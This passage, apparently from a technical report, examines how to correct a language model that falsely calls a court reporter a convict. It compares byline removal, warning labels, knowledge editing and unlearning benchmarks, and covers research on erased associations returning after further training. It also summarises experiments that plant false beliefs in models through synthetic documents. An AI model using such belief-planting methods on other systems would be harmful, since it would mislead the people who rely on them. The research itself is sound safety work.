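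A more promising approach is to write the role into each article in ordinary sentences, with wording that varies between reports. One might begin "Tilda Marrick, who covered the trial for the Courier, heard the defendant plead guilty". This sentence states why Marrick was there and attributes the crime to someone else. Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment with invented countries showed that the form of the text can determine whether a model learns a relation or only that two names go together. However, a person or a model would have to rewrite 300 articles without introducing mistakes, and nobody has shown that the new sentences would outweigh the old pattern.

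### Labels that warn the model

A company might prefer to keep the articles as they are and add a warning, such as "The author of this report is not the person on trial." Slocum and colleagues tried something similar with false claims they planted by training on synthetic documents, to test whether a model would learn less from a document it had good reason to distrust.

In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which statements were untrue. A third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it recognized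 that they were false, but it didn't apply this knowledge while learning from them.

One instruction did work when the researchers put the false claims into conversations instead of documents. At the top of each conversation, they told the model to pretend that the claims were true. After this training, the model did not treat the claims as true when the instruction was absent. The same instruction on ordinary documents blocked the egregious claims but only weakened others. The researchers suspect that pretending lets the model store the material as part of a role, separate from what it would normally assert. This method would be hard to apply to Marrick's reports because a pretraining corpus consists mainly of documents. The reports also contain no false claims for the model to pretend are true.

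The apparent credibility of a source also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues revised the same documents to feature real and respected people and institutions, believable but invented ones, or none, and the model came to believe the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief a little on some tests, but this changed much more of the text. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources, so the question is still open. For now, though, labeling the Courier as reliable, or the blogger who quoted Marrick as unreliable, looks like a poor way to correct the model.

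The claim that a court convicted Tilda Marrick of fraud is false but plausible, and warnings barely affected claims of that kind in the experiment. A warning above each of her reports might fail for the same reason. However, the correction would be easier here, because the experiment's notices had to counteract thousands of documents that asserted the false claim in detail, whereas none of Marrick's reports contains a claim that she committed a crime. The warning only has to state a relation that the article leaves out. But if the model learned mostly from which words appeared together, the warning would only put the word "trial" near her byline 300 more times.

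### What dropping bylines loses and misses

Replacing the byline with a neutral marker is the better-supported choice, but it has a drawback for the reporter. Bernklau wanted Copilot to describe his articles, and a model trained without his bylines would have had little to describe. It also couldn't identify who covered a particular trial, and if a user insisted on a name, it might generate a made-up one or the name of a colleague whose byline was still in the training text.

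If a company removed all journalists' bylines from its training text, its models might also become worse at interpreting bylines. The text would contain fewer examples in which the name above a story is the writer's, but the models would still have to process bylines whenever a search fetched a live news page. Misreading a byline on such a page may have caused the errors about Bernklau. A marker such as "By PERSON12" would reduce this risk, because it keeps the form of a byline and hides only the writer's name. This is a reason to prefer placeholders to deletion, although the neutral sentences that Oji and colleagues inserted in place of facts sometimes did more harm than removing the facts.

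Some reporters might welcome anonymity for other reasons. Hatwar and colleagues warn that large news collections with author names make it easy to find and harass everyone who writes about a contentious subject. A court reporter who covers organized crime could reasonably not want a chatbot to list her articles.

The remedy would also leave Marrick's name on the ten pages by other people that mention her beside crimes. Her name could remain in the reports themselves too, for instance in an email address at the foot of the page or in a sentence such as "the judge told Tilda Marrick". A text can contain many such traces of its writer. To test whether models could identify a writer, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) removed bylines, affiliations, email addresses, acknowledgments, author biographies, editors' introductions and links to personal pages,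 but some clues, such as writers citing their own earlier work, remained.

As that paper's title indicates, a model may recognize an author from the writing alone. The risk is probably small for Marrick. To connect an unsigned report with her, a model would need other samples of her writing with her name attached, and the remedy removes most of those. The risk would be larger for a well-known columnist with several books.

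Copies are a more ordinary problem. The invented corpus contains each of her reports once, but real newspapers share stories, and other sites repost or summarize them. A rule written for the Courier's page layout would clean the original but miss a copy that says "Tilda Marrick reports" in its second paragraph. Missed copies could matter, because models can learn from scattered text. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the phrases scattered through those pages.

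It is also unclear how many bylines reach a model. According to Fan and colleagues, companies normally discard author names along with other metadata when they prepare training text, though a name printed in the body of the page can survive. Before changing anything, a company should count how many of the 300 reports still carry Marrick's name after its usual cleaning. If only a few do, most of the false association must come from other pages, and a byline filter would remove almost nothing.

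## Comparing corrected models with a model that never saw the documents

A byline filter or an exclusion list does not change the model already in use. One way to judge a correction to that model is to compare the corrected model with the retrained reference model, which is trained on the same corpus without the source documents. Work on unlearning has long treated the reference model as the ideal, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does. But many studies never train one, and its answers might not satisfy Tilda Marrick.

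### The definition

Let D be the training corpus, F the documents to forget, and D minus F everything else. Training involves chance (in the starting weights, for example), so two runs on the same documents give two slightly different models. The definition that Yoon and colleagues defend therefore compares the whole range of models each procedure could produce. Write Θ′ for the corrected model and Θ_R for a model trained on D minus F. Exact unlearning requires

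distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R

Almost nobody can achieve this with a large model, so approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions to stay below some tolerance. Researchers can measure the distance between the models' weights or between their answers. One common version comes from privacy research and uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

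P(Θ′ in S) ≤ e^ε × P(Θ_R in S) + δ

P(Θ_R in S) ≤ e^ε × P(Θ′ in S) + δ

Let S be the set of models that output the claim that Marrick is a convict, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If 20% of retrained models would still output it, the first line holds only if at most 22.1% of corrected models do too. The second holds only if at least 18.1% do, so a method that removed the error every time would fail.

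The definition also assumes that F consists of whole documents. If a company only removes bylines, the natural comparison is with a model trained on the same reports without Marrick's name. That model may answer differently from one that never saw the reports.

Yoon and colleagues want different names for methods that don't aim to match the reference model. Suppression makes certain answers less probable. Obfuscation scrambles the model's internal representations so that its answers on a topic become unreliable. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know", and knowledge editing overwrites one answer with another. They consider all four useful, but none guarantees a match.

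People who ask for unlearning may want different things. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, where the model behaves as if it had never trained on the documents, from knowledge-level unlearning, which removes everything a model could learn from them. If F contains Marrick's 300 reports, data-level unlearning lets the model keep any verdict that another newspaper also covered. Knowledge-level unlearning would remove those verdicts too, which nobody in her case wants.

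### How a silent model passes

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to avoid the subject of Marrick, then asks "Who is Tilda Marrick?" many times and counts the accusations. The percentages here are invented:

| Answer | Uncorrected model | Silent model | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a court reporter | 20% | 1% | 60% |
| I don't know | 10% | 98% | 30% |
| She was convicted of fraud | 70% | 1% | 10% |

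The silent model has the best score on this test, ahead of even the reference model. But it has lost nearly all of its correct answers, while the reference model answers correctly more often than the uncorrected model.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a measure called FADE that would expose the difference. It draws answers, x, from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

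FADE = average of log(p_ref(x) / p_cor(x)) over the reference model's answers + average of log(p_cor(x) / p_ref(x)) over the corrected model's answers

The measure is zero when the two models answer alike. With natural logarithms, the uncorrected model in the table is 1.8 from the reference model and the silent one is 3.4, so silencing the model moved it further from the reference. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where many of the unlearning methods they tested left the model further from the reference than before.

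Marrick would still prefer the silent model to the uncorrected one. FADE measures a missing "court reporter" and a false "convicted of fraud" on the same scale, but she considers them very different.

### TOFU and the statistical test

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining a large model from scratch for every experiment, which would take too much computation. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then briefly fine-tuned existing models such as Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs. No earlier training text mentions these authors, so the researchers can produce a reference model by repeating only the fine-tuning without the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten.

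For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

The probabilities are adjusted for length, and the wrong answers follow the same template as the right one. For example, one wrong answer about a writer of historical fiction is that her primary genre is romance. If a model retains information about her, the ratio of the wrong answers' probability to the right answer's should be low.

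They then compare the ratios from the corrected model with those from the reference model using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets. They call the resulting p-value forget quality. The correction passes if this value is above 0.05, which means the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. Reference models trained on different shares of the authors scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against each other on questions about authors that none of them had been trained on. A model trained on 20 authors meant to be forgotten scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against one that wasn't.

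The test gets more lenient as the number of questions shrinks. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, the curves for 20 authors (400 questions) can differ by about 10 percentage points before the model fails. The limit is about 30 points for 2 authors and would be about 43 for one person with 20 questions. A pass for Marrick alone would therefore be very weak evidence that the corrected model matches one that never saw the documents.

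None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed the test, even when the model had to forget only 2 authors. Some methods passed with more authors, but by then the models were unusable. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can pass because it assigns about equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so they report model utility separately, as a score of what the model can still do.

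Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they applied knowledge editing to TOFU. They used ROME to make the model answer every question about 20 authors with the word "dummy". They also tried IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts examples of the new answers, here wrong ones, in the prompt. Gradient difference, an unlearning method, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable while continuing to train it on the others. Word overlap measures how similar the model's answer is to the original one, with 1 as a perfect match.

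| Llama-2-7B | Word overlap, forgotten authors | Word overlap, other invented authors | Model utility | Forget quality (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 1 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| IKE, wrong answers | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 10⁻²⁵ |

ROME passes the test, but the edited model can hardly answer questions about anyone in the dataset, including the authors it should remember. IKE does better, but the model gives the old answers again when it is run without the special prompt. Neither behaves like the reference model, which answers questions about the forgotten authors fluently and uses many of the same words as the correct answers.

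The choice of test answers also matters. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent (training in reverse, to make the forgotten text less probable) on 2 TOFU authors. When they tested the model with reworded answers, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.7 to −5.0, which is still a failure but looks like real progress. Yet the model could repeat, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The score was −31 with the original answers, so the training had barely affected the exact sentences it was meant to remove.

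### MUSE

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used BBC articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. For each, they started with a model that had never seen the material, then trained one copy on all of it and a reference copy on everything except the text to be forgotten. Their benchmark has six criteria. A corrected model should not recite the forgotten text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was trained on it. It should also keep its other knowledge and handle both large and repeated requests to forget text.

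Only the privacy criterion measures a distance from the reference model. It uses a membership test, which tries to tell the forgotten articles from similar ones that the model never saw by how familiar each looks to the model. AUC summarizes how well the test separates them, with 0.5 for guessing. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC of the corrected model − AUC of the reference model) / AUC of the reference model

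For the news articles, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. The uncorrected model's AUC was close to 0, meaning the articles to be forgotten looked far more familiar than the unseen ones, which gives a PrivLeak of almost −100%. Some methods overshot to about +108% by making those articles look so unfamiliar that they could be told apart from the unseen ones.

MUSE treats lower scores for reciting and answering as better, even when they fall below the reference model's. The reference model scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about news articles it had never read, presumably because many answers are guessable or share words with the question. Gradient ascent scored 0, which MUSE counts as a complete success, but it also scored 0 on the articles the model was supposed to remember, where the reference model scored 55. Although this model had stopped answering questions about the news, it was the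 nearest to the reference on privacy, with a PrivLeak of 5.2%, the closest to zero of any method on the news articles.

An approach that protects other knowledge can remove too little of the targeted knowledge. One variant of gradient ascent penalized changes to the model's answers about articles it was meant to retain. The model kept a score of 44.8 on those articles, but it still scored 50.2 on the ones it was meant to forget, well above the reference model.

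### RWKU, where nobody can build the reference model

In TOFU and MUSE, researchers can train a model without the documents because they added those documents themselves. A company that cannot find the source documents cannot leave them out. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this situation. It names 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, but supplies neither the documents to forget nor the ones to keep. The model can write its own text about each person to use in place of the missing documents.

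The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of which are designed to trick the model into revealing information about them, for instance through role-play or by asking the question in reverse. Another 11,379 questions test closely related knowledge that the model should retain. Models that seemed to have forgotten a person when asked ordinary questions revealed more about that person on fill-in-the-blank and trick questions.

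Yoon and colleagues classify RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, because it doesn't show how a model that never saw the documents would answer. They also note that some later studies use TOFU without its reference model, which makes it the same kind of test.

For a deployed chatbot, RWKU's trick questions are probably more useful to Marrick than a p-value. But the benchmark's scoring would suit her badly, because a model scores well by forgetting everything about a person. The answer "Tilda Marrick is a court reporter" would count as a failure.

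### Knowledge editing against unlearning on Llama 2

In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues test whether editing can be used for unlearning. They edited models to answer certain questions with some form of "I don't know", then compared the result with standard unlearning methods. The table shows the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones after attempts to make it forget 40 real-world facts. The overlap was 0.82 before any change.

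| Method | Type | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Training toward "I don't know" | Unlearning | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | Editing | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| WISE (stores edits in a side memory) | Editing | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 0.08 | 0.69 |

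ROME removed the 40 unwanted facts but also nearly everything else. AlphaEdit left slightly more of the unwanted facts but kept most of the others, which is clearly the better result. This is consistent with long runs of ordinary edits, where ROME fails much sooner than AlphaEdit.

ROME's poor result is therefore mostly due to the number of edits. Li and colleagues had 80 facts to forget. They joined the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal, which reduced the number of edits to 16. They scored each method by adding the overlap on kept facts to one minus the overlap on forgotten facts, so a useless model gets about 1 and a perfect one gets 2. Merging the questions raised ROME's score from 1.0 to 1.62, almost level with AlphaEdit's 1.64. Marrick needs only one edit or a few, so the gap between the two methods should be much smaller than in the table.

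AlphaEdit's lead is also uncertain. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap on facts to forget was still 0.52 after its edits. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a set of invented contracts and then tried to remove 20 facts from them, the overlap on the remaining facts was only 0.25 with AlphaEdit, compared with 0.80 with gradient difference. Some of AlphaEdit's apparent refusals were strings of odd tokens, such as clock times.

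Li and colleagues call retraining without the forgotten data the ideal, but they compared none of these models with a retrained one. That comparison was hardly feasible for facts that Llama 2 learned in its original training, but for the contracts it would have needed only a short training run. Without it, their scores show which methods stop a model from stating the facts with the least damage to the model, but not which method produces the model closest to one that never learned them.

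### One formula for both

Luo and colleagues, whose KnowledgeSmith experiments found that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough, also wrote the two as a single problem. The developer looks for new weights that minimize

distance from the target answers + λ₁ × change in unrelated answers + λ₂ × change in the weights

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. In this scheme editing and unlearning differ only in their targets. An edit aims at a particular answer, such as "Paris is the capital of Germany". Unlearning aims at a neutral one, as if the last word of that sentence were blank.

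For the question "Did a court ever convict Tilda Marrick?", the target of an edit would be "no". A neutral target might give "yes" and "no" equal probability, and the chatbot would then accuse her in half of its answers. The reference model's answers could also serve as the target, but Luo and colleagues did not train such a model.

They also did not test the neutral target. Their adapted unlearning method targeted new facts, as the editor did, so the experiments compare two ways of replacing an answer. Unlearning was much faster (about 0.2 hours for 1,000 examples, compared with 6 for AlphaEdit) and kept the models' accuracy on other subjects at 63 to 82%. But it raised accuracy on the changed subject by at most 30%, while editing reached 50 to 60% in economics.

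They also compared the weight matrices before and after correction. Editing mostly rotated the directions in which a matrix acts and stretched them only mildly. Unlearning shrank some directions sharply, which would weaken whatever the model represents there. Although the comparison alone can't establish it, this may explain why unlearning left old answers in place more often, since a weakened association can still be the strongest one available.

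Peripheral facts were easier to change than broad ones on which other facts depend, and a fact about one local reporter is very peripheral.

### Whether the retrained model is the right target

The retrained model may be a poor target because it could also be wrong about Marrick. Deletion can leave it guessing, and the wording of a question about convictions could easily lead it to answer "yes".

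A model that never saw the documents might also arrive at the falsehood by generalizing from the remaining ones. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's reference model often gives correct answers about invented authors it never trained on, apparently because they resemble the authors it did train on. The effect is larger in image recognition. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), retrained classifiers still labeled 38% of the removed pictures correctly on one dataset and 63% on another, while the paper's own unlearning method got none right. Those models generalized to correct answers, but a model could generalize to a false one too. If its training data leads it to misidentify other court reporters as defendants, it could make the same mistake about Marrick without having seen any of her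 articles.

Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that they concern a different goal. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular documents, not to guarantee that the model's answers are true or that it abstains. If a retrained model would invent something, a correctly unlearned one should too. If the remaining documents support an answer, both models should be able to give it. A company that still wants the chatbot to abstain has made a policy decision, and should describe and test it as one.

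This is convincing as an argument about terminology. It also means that unlearning is the wrong standard for correcting a false association. An edit is meant to make the model's answer true, whereas deletion is meant to remove the documents' influence. Removing that influence corrects the answer only when the remaining documents lead the model to the right one. The two goals also conflict over the trials, because a correctly unlearned model has to lose any verdict that only Marrick reported. An edited model that retains such a verdict would fail the comparison with the reference model, although keeping it is one of the best reasons to choose an edit.

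The reference model is still useful for finding the cause of the error. Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller retraining study when a full one isn't feasible. A company could train several small models on a sample of its corpus with Marrick's reports and several without them, then ask them all about her. If only the models trained on the reports call her a convict, excluding the reports from the next training run should help. If both groups do, deletion won't fix the answer, and the company will have to edit the model or add documents that explain her job. A small model may learn nothing about someone so obscure, though, and the company would then have to repeat the pages that name her until the model did.

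## Whether the association returns after further training

After correcting a model, a company usually trains it further on new tasks, conversations or recent news, and eventually trains a successor from scratch. The false association between Tilda Marrick and a conviction could return at any of these points, in three ways. Training on unrelated text can gradually undo an edit. An association that seemed to be gone can return because traces of it remain in the weights. A model can also learn the falsehood from new documents about her.

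The text used for further training helps to show whether a false association remained in the weights or was learned again. If the model starts calling a woman a convict again after training on text that never mentions her, the answer must have come from something already in the weights. If it does so only after training on new articles about her, it probably learned the association from those articles.

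### How many edits survive unrelated training

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models and then trained them to answer commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which many companies use and which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

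The table shows the success rate of 100 edits from zsRE, the stricter of the two common benchmarks.

| Model and editing method | Before further training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
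| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Across these models and up to 10,000 edits, edit success fell by an average of 38% of its starting value after full fine-tuning and by 29 to 30% after LoRA or DoRA. The drop after full fine-tuning ranged from about 5% on GPT-J to 74% on Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J holds its edits better because the edited matrix is larger, but by their figures it is only 14% larger, which seems far too little to explain the gap.

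Edits were more likely to survive further training when the model had fewer of them. After LoRA training on GPT-J, 5% of the successful MEMIT edits failed when the model had 100 edits, compared with 16% when it had 10,000. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, 25% of the successful ones failed. A correction to Marrick's entry alone should therefore be more likely to last than one made together with corrections for every other court reporter.

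AlphaEdit was usually the more fragile method. On Llama 2 with 100 edits, it lost 35 percentage points after LoRA training, while MEMIT lost 10. Cheng and colleagues think the projection may be the cause, because it confines the edit to little-used directions, which later training can overwrite without any penalty. This is plausible, but Yang, Fu and colleagues found that the projection barely restricts the edit in Llama 3. If that also holds for Llama 2, something else must explain the fragility. On GPT-J, LoRA training had almost no effect on AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits, though CounterFact is the more lenient benchmark.

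A few edits began to work only after the unrelated training. One was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After further training it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between edits made in the same batch, since an edit that favors "Russian" for one person may suppress "English" for another. When training erases one of the two, the other can take effect. The average can therefore stay stable while many edits change, some failing and others starting to work.

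The content of the later training seems to matter too. In five of six comparisons, edits did worse after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, than after training on the commonsense questions. Most of the differences were small, but one was 14 points. A year of news also contains many facts, so training on it may weaken an edit more than training on the commonsense questions did.

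### Why facts from pretraining last longer

The model's false association of Marrick with a conviction came from its original training, while the correction is an edit, and the two may not be equally durable. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the durability of these two kinds of association in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They chose facts that a model already answered confidently, changed 50 of them, and left another 100 unchanged for comparison. With ROME they made one edit at a time, which is closer to Marrick's case than a batch of 100. They removed any later training text that contained keywords from the test questions, so that further training could neither contradict an edit nor reinforce an old fact.

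After they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to follow instructions, these shares of the answers were still in place:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Untouched facts from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN (a second network computes the edit) | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The difference is larger than it looks in the table. Nearly all of the loss in the last column happened during the edit, before the instruction training began. (Losing nearly a fifth of such facts to the edit is surprising, given how little damage single edits did in the experiments by Yang, Sun and colleagues.) MALMEN's edits started at 100%, so their loss came during the training, even though they ended at the same percentage as the untouched facts.

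On GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the new answers above 99%, yet these edits survived further training less well than untouched facts, whose probability averaged around 60%. Wen and Zhang suggest that this is because a model learns a pretraining fact from many differently worded sentences and spreads it over many layers, whereas ROME forces one wording into one layer. If they are right, a correction taught through thousands of varied documents should outlast a ROME edit. That would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety in the documents made a planted belief carry over to indirect questions.

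On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived worst when the later training used web text, film reviews or instructions, and best when it used short factual statements in the same format as the edits. A test that used only such statements would overstate how well ROME's edits survive further training.

When an edit wears off, the model may return to the old answer or give a new one. Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit and 29.7% partway through the first pass over the web text. After two passes, the most probable answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, not Microsoft. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed the workplace of the French engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training the model answered London. In another of their examples, the original answer returned.

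Wen and Zhang take this drift as a sign that ROME erases the old fact well. But they had removed text that mentioned the old fact, so nothing in the later training could have brought Microsoft back. For Marrick, drift to a related answer could be harmless, as when an occupation changes from "court reporter" to "journalist". But if the company had instead lowered the probability of "fraud" after "Tilda Marrick was convicted of", the related answers would be other crimes, which could be nearly as bad as the original error.

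An obvious precaution is to freeze the edited layers during later training. In Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL, edits to an early layer survived as well as pretraining facts when only the last few of the 48 layers were trained. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. Training only the unedited layers reduced edit success from 96% to 72%, whereas training all the layers left it at 98%. They argue that when fewer layers can change, each has to change more, which disrupts an edit spread over several layers. However, in their main results for the same model, method and number of edits, success after training all the layers was 48 to 66%. This large discrepancy makes their comparison a weak reason to reject the precaution. Freezing layers as Wen and Zhang did also makes the model slower to learn anything new.

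### Text of the same form can revive an erased answer

Unlearning methods often suppress an answer without supplying a new one, and further training can bring the old answer back. Researchers call this benign relearning when the training text is harmless and doesn't contain the answer.

Further training can restore some of what a model has unlearned, sometimes even when the training text is on a different topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this with BLUR, a set of relearning texts at three levels of relevance to the erased material. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the first text described Harry Potter, the second was about wizards and magic in general, and the third was Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answers and the original model's was 0.29. It rose to 0.49 after training on the Harry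 Potter text and 0.35 after the text about magic, and stayed at 0.29 after Lorem ipsum. For models that had unlearned facts about famous people, however, text about car brands restored about as much as text about films and celebrities.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the role of topic. The three texts differed in length, and Hu's group trained for one pass over each, so the models took more training steps on some than on others. When Yoon's group equalized the steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions even Lorem ipsum did about as well. (Taking the best score favors whichever text produces the most erratic results, but it would be odd for that to be filler every time.)

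They then separated topic from sentence form, using TOFU's invented authors. They made Llama 2 unlearn ten of the authors and checked whether it could still give their full names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One relearning text contained other questions about the same authors, for example where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences were in form, they used

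similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the erased questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors' other details. Training on other authors' names was also much better at restoring the erased names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of this training brought the names back, while no amount of training on the same authors' other details did, even though those details included the names.

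The reason seems to be that unlearning had suppressed the wrong words. Every erased answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", and the method could lower the probability of the whole answer most easily by attacking that shared phrase. Yoon and colleagues compared how improbable the two parts had become:

loss ratio = average loss on the shared phrase / average loss on the name

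The ratio rose during unlearning, so unlearning was suppressing the phrase more than the name. Further training on other authors' names made the phrase probable again, and the erased name returned with it.

Suppose a company makes a model unlearn the sentence "Tilda Marrick was convicted of fraud", and Marrick is a court reporter. Court news contains thousands of sentences of that form about other people, and further training on them can make "was convicted of" likely again after her name, even if none of them mention her.

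An easy defense is to vary the wording of the erased questions. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them in many forms before the unlearning, the average similarity fell to 0.22 and the loss ratio settled near 1, so the method was suppressing names and phrases about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the remaining authors rising from 0.16 to a still poor 0.31 out of 1. A company that wanted to suppress the claim about Marrick would therefore have good reason to do so in many wordings.

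### Watching the weights retrace their steps

In a large model, nobody can see whether an answer that returns after further training was in the weights all along. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to interpret. Each network learned a logical rule by reporting whether any of several clauses was true. A typical clause was true when four particular inputs were all on. The weights of a trained network show which inputs belong to which clause.

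One clause was erased in three ways. Gradient ascent adjusted the network's weights to increase its error on that clause. The task-vector method trained the network further on the clause, recorded how the weights changed, and then moved the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trained a new network to copy the old one, using only examples of the other clauses. Each resulting network was then trained for up to 60 passes over the data to see when it would again recognize 80% of the erased clause's examples.

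| Erasure method | Typical passes to recover, training on the erased clause | Typical passes to recover, training only on other clauses | Networks that never recovered when trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | 100% |

The first two methods had barely changed the structure that encoded the clause. The distance between the weights before and after was at most 0.017 for these methods and about 1 for distillation, on a scale where 0 means the two point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles.

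A shallow erasure could come undone by accident, if any small disturbance were enough to reverse it. To check, Kodama and colleagues took the change in a clause's weights during recovery and measured how much of it lay along the line between the erased weights and the original ones:

parallel fraction = length of the part along that line / length of the whole change

If four weights moved at random, this value would average about 0.4. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, even when the training used only other clauses, so the weights were reversing their earlier movement. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the clauses share features, so that training on one clause restores what the others depend on.

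These networks are far smaller than a chatbot, and a clause is much more clearly defined than a fact about a person, but the result agrees with the experiments on invented authors. The exception was the distilled network, a fresh network that had never learned the erased clause and so had no old weights to return to. It is the nearest equivalent to a model retrained without Marrick's reports.

### How long the traces last

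Companies sometimes keep training a model for a long time after a correction, and the traces might eventually fade. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. Its grammar had four levels, like letters, words, phrases and sentences, and at each level a symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then continued training on text that used only half the rules.

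The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret those rules in the input. That ability broke down only after many times as much training.

The two processes had different causes. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and t the number of updates. If the updates keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves a distance of about η t. If they push it at random, they partly cancel out, and the distance grows only as η √t. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

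steady push: t ∝ 1/η

random drift: t ∝ 1/η²

Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that the time a model took to stop producing a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time it took to lose the underlying representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a third of the learning rate, the model would take three times as long to stop producing the rule and nine times as long to lose the representation. Companies prefer low learning rates when they train a finished model further, so traces of the rule would last longer.

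They also tested relearning by returning the models to the full grammar at different points. Models returned between the two stages relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. After the slow drift ended, only the top level kept this advantage. The lowest level never had it, because a new model learns those rules almost immediately, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. This test used a single run, so the exact times aren't reliable.

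Similarly, when a model trained on English and French was trained further on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to degrade only after about that step. If French text returned to the training data before then, the model immediately began writing French again.

These experiments involved the rules of a language rather than a fact about one reporter, and they narrowed the training text without teaching anything that contradicted the old rules. Still, a correction that passes every test after brief training could easily be at the intermediate stage, where the false answer is gone but its basis remains. Waiting for random drift to remove the rest would be a bad plan, because nothing directs the drift at Marrick in particular.

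### Relearning after deletion and after unlearning

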